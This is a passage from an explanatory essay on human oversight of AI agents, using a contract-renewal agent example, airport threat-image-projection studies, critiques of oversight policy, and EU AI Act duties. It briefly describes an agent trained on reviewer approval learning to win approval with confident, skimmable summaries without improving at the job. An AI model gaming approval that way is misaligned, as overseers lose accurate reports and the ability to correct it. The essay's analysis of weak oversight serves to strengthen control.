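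Some actions should not depend on a quick approval. The check in Anthropic's system is designed never to approve sending secrets to an outside destination, so a user who wants to do this has to leave the automatic mode or run the command personally. The renewal agent could have a similar rule against signing contracts, and a limit of 20 offers a day. If it used last year's price list and somebody noticed within a day, the firm would then have 20 offers to correct instead of 1,000. A limit like this uses none of the managers' attention on an ordinary day. It does little about unrecorded promises, because the agent would still send the wrong offers, only more slowly.

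### Testing the reviewers

Inserting a mistake on purpose can show whether reviewers would catch one, which a log of approvals can't do. Airports have done this for years with threat image projection, in which software adds a picture of a bomb, gun or knife to the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. The screener presses a button if they see something suspicious, and the software immediately shows whether the threat was fictional. It then removes the picture so that the screener can examine the real bag.

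Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed about 1.2 million of these tests on 728 screeners at one European airport over four years. They compared the results with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to take real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners found the item in 79% of the covert tests, and those who did better on the inserted images found it more often. The researchers estimate that a screener with an average chance of finding a real item would have about an 85% chance if their score on the inserted images were one standard deviation higher.

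Screeners' scores on the inserted images are more useful for comparing screeners than for predicting how many real threats they will catch. Screeners did better on these images than in the covert tests, so a score of 90% doesn't mean that someone finds 90% of real weapons. An earlier study cited by Buser and colleagues found a link between scores on the two kinds of test in one dataset but not in another.

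Some inserted images are also easier to spot because they look wrong, for example when a bomb lies at an odd angle to the laptop, watch and belt in the same tray. *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025) found such flaws in about one image in six. It estimated that screeners would miss 12.8% of the images instead of 11.7% if none had badly aligned items, so misalignment has little effect on scores.

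A firm could test its managers in the same way by showing them draft offers that contain a known error and that the software will never send. Unrecorded promises are harder to test for, because the firm doesn't know which customers received them. It could instead leave a recorded discount out of a draft and see whether the manager notices without looking it up. The share of managers who notice would be a rough upper limit on the share who would notice a missing unrecorded promise, because managers probably remember the promises they wrote down better than the ones they didn't.

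Scoring one person fairly takes many tests. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 tests per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners and the rest was chance. They recommend a reliability of at least 0.8 if a low score has consequences for the screener, and reaching that took 214 tests on average. Reliability fell as average scores rose above 90%, because screeners then differed less from one another.

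The airport inserted threats into about 3% of images. At that rate, a programmer who answers 100 approval prompts a day would complete 100 tests in about seven weeks. An account manager with 500 renewals a year would complete only 15, and would need more than six years to reach 100. The firm therefore can't fairly rank its account managers this way, but it can measure them as a group. Twenty managers would complete 300 tests a year, enough to estimate their overall catch rate to within about six percentage points.

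At 3%, the tests take little time, and they make errors more common, which may help reviewers notice real ones. The loss of trust could be a bigger problem. Mitchell and colleagues warn that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers can reuse the data to judge performance. Some airports already reward or penalise screeners for their scores. A manager who expects a penalty may reject any offer that looks slightly odd. Someone who rejected everything would pass every test, so the firm also needs to count how many good offers people refuse. It would be fairer to tell managers in advance that tests happen, as the airport did, and to use the results to change the prompts or the workload before blaming anyone.

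### Is human oversight worth requiring?

Green (2021) argues in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* that such policies can make things worse. Of the 41 policies and proposals Green examined from around the world, some restrict decisions made solely by software, some insist that officials keep their discretion, and some call for "meaningful" human oversight. Green objects that an agency can satisfy the first kind by having a person approve everything. The other two require more, but most of the research Green reviewed suggests that people are bad at judging when an algorithm is wrong. Explanations often don't help, and can make people trust incorrect advice more.

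Green argues that requiring human oversight does harm, because it makes a flawed system look safe enough to adopt and shifts the blame to the person overseeing it. In Detroit, police arrested the wrong man after a false match by a facial recognition system. The police chief blamed sloppy investigative work, although he had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The detective had little influence over the decision to buy the system.

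A firm can do the same thing without meaning to. If the renewal agent leaves out a discount and the log shows that an account manager clicked "approve", the manager will probably get the blame, even if the firm sent them 80 requests that day.

Green's evidence is limited because it mostly concerns tools that made predictions and left the decision to an official, whereas an agent carries out the action. Not all of it is negative, since one evaluation found that child welfare staff in Pennsylvania overrode many of their algorithm's errors. Green still wants people involved, but would require an agency to show in writing that an algorithm suits the decision and that evidence supports the planned form of oversight, and then get public approval. A private firm has no equivalent of public approval, but it could easily adopt the written justification.

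Bainbridge (1983) observed that a designer who tries to eliminate the operator still leaves the operator to do whatever the designer can't work out how to automate. The operator may end up with an arbitrary collection of tasks and little support for doing them. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) cites another of Bainbridge's points, that the operator's contribution becomes more crucial as the control system becomes more advanced. An operator who rarely does the work gets little practice for taking over.

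With renewals, this problem affects knowledge more than skill. Before the firm had an agent, the account manager phoned each customer about the renewal and learned who had left, who was unhappy and what they expected to pay. Once the agent sends the offers, many of those calls stop. Two years later, the agent asks the manager whether a customer expects a special price, but the manager hasn't spoken to that customer since the agent took over. The agent has removed a source of context it depends on. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that people regularly work without AI to maintain their skills. If each manager personally handled one renewal in ten, they would also keep learning things that aren't in any record.

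Mitchell and colleagues go further than Bainbridge, arguing that overseeing agents itself damages the abilities that oversight requires. Their evidence includes developers' own accounts, experiments on over-reliance, and a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. None of this shows how overseers of agents change over several years. Mitchell and colleagues answer the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines, by arguing that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise. That difference is real, but it doesn't show how large or lasting the damage is.

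They also warn that if developers treat approval as a sign of success when they train or adjust an agent, tired reviewers will reward it for confident summaries that are easy to skim. The agent could then become better at getting approval without becoming better at the job. A firm should therefore not judge its renewal agent by how often managers approve its offers.

Defenders of human oversight value judgement and accountability. Rules can't anticipate every case, and an official who can depart from them can respond to a particular person's circumstances. Green accepts this, and argues that decisions which need a lot of discretion may not suit algorithms at all. For example, a rule could not replace the judgement of the account manager who knows that a customer was promised 15%. Accountability also matters to the customer, who wants to complain to someone with the power to put things right.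 But naming an approver provides accountability only if that person had the time and information to decide differently. Otherwise, whoever designed the process should be accountable.

Much of this dispute depends on whether reviewers improve a particular system's results, which a firm can test by deliberately leaving discounts out of test offers and counting how many of the omissions managers notice. If they notice 60%, asking them is clearly worthwhile. If they notice 5%, the approval step gives little protection, and the firm should use the same hours to get managers' promises recorded as they make them.

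### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to watch for anomalies, interpret the output, and disregard, override or stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine recommends.

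Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use a system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. To the extent that deployers control the input data, they must also ensure that it is relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. A contact list full of people who have left their jobs would probably not meet this requirement. But the duty concerns data that the system receives, so it does not obviously cover a promise that nobody entered into the system.

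Neither set of duties applies yet. They were due to take effect for many systems on 2 August 2026, but National Law Review reports that an amendment postponed them when it came into force on 27 July. The new date for stand-alone high-risk systems is 2 December 2027, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a page from Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS. The law firm VdA gives 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems built into products such as medical devices and machinery.

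The stand-alone category includes AI used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. It would probably cover an agent used in the EU to help decide whom to dismiss, as Luna did in San Francisco, but not one that renews software contracts between businesses.

Neither article sets a minimum share of mistakes that a human overseer must catch. A firm could appoint a trained reviewer with full authority to stop its agent and still not know how often the reviewer would stop the agent when it was wrong.
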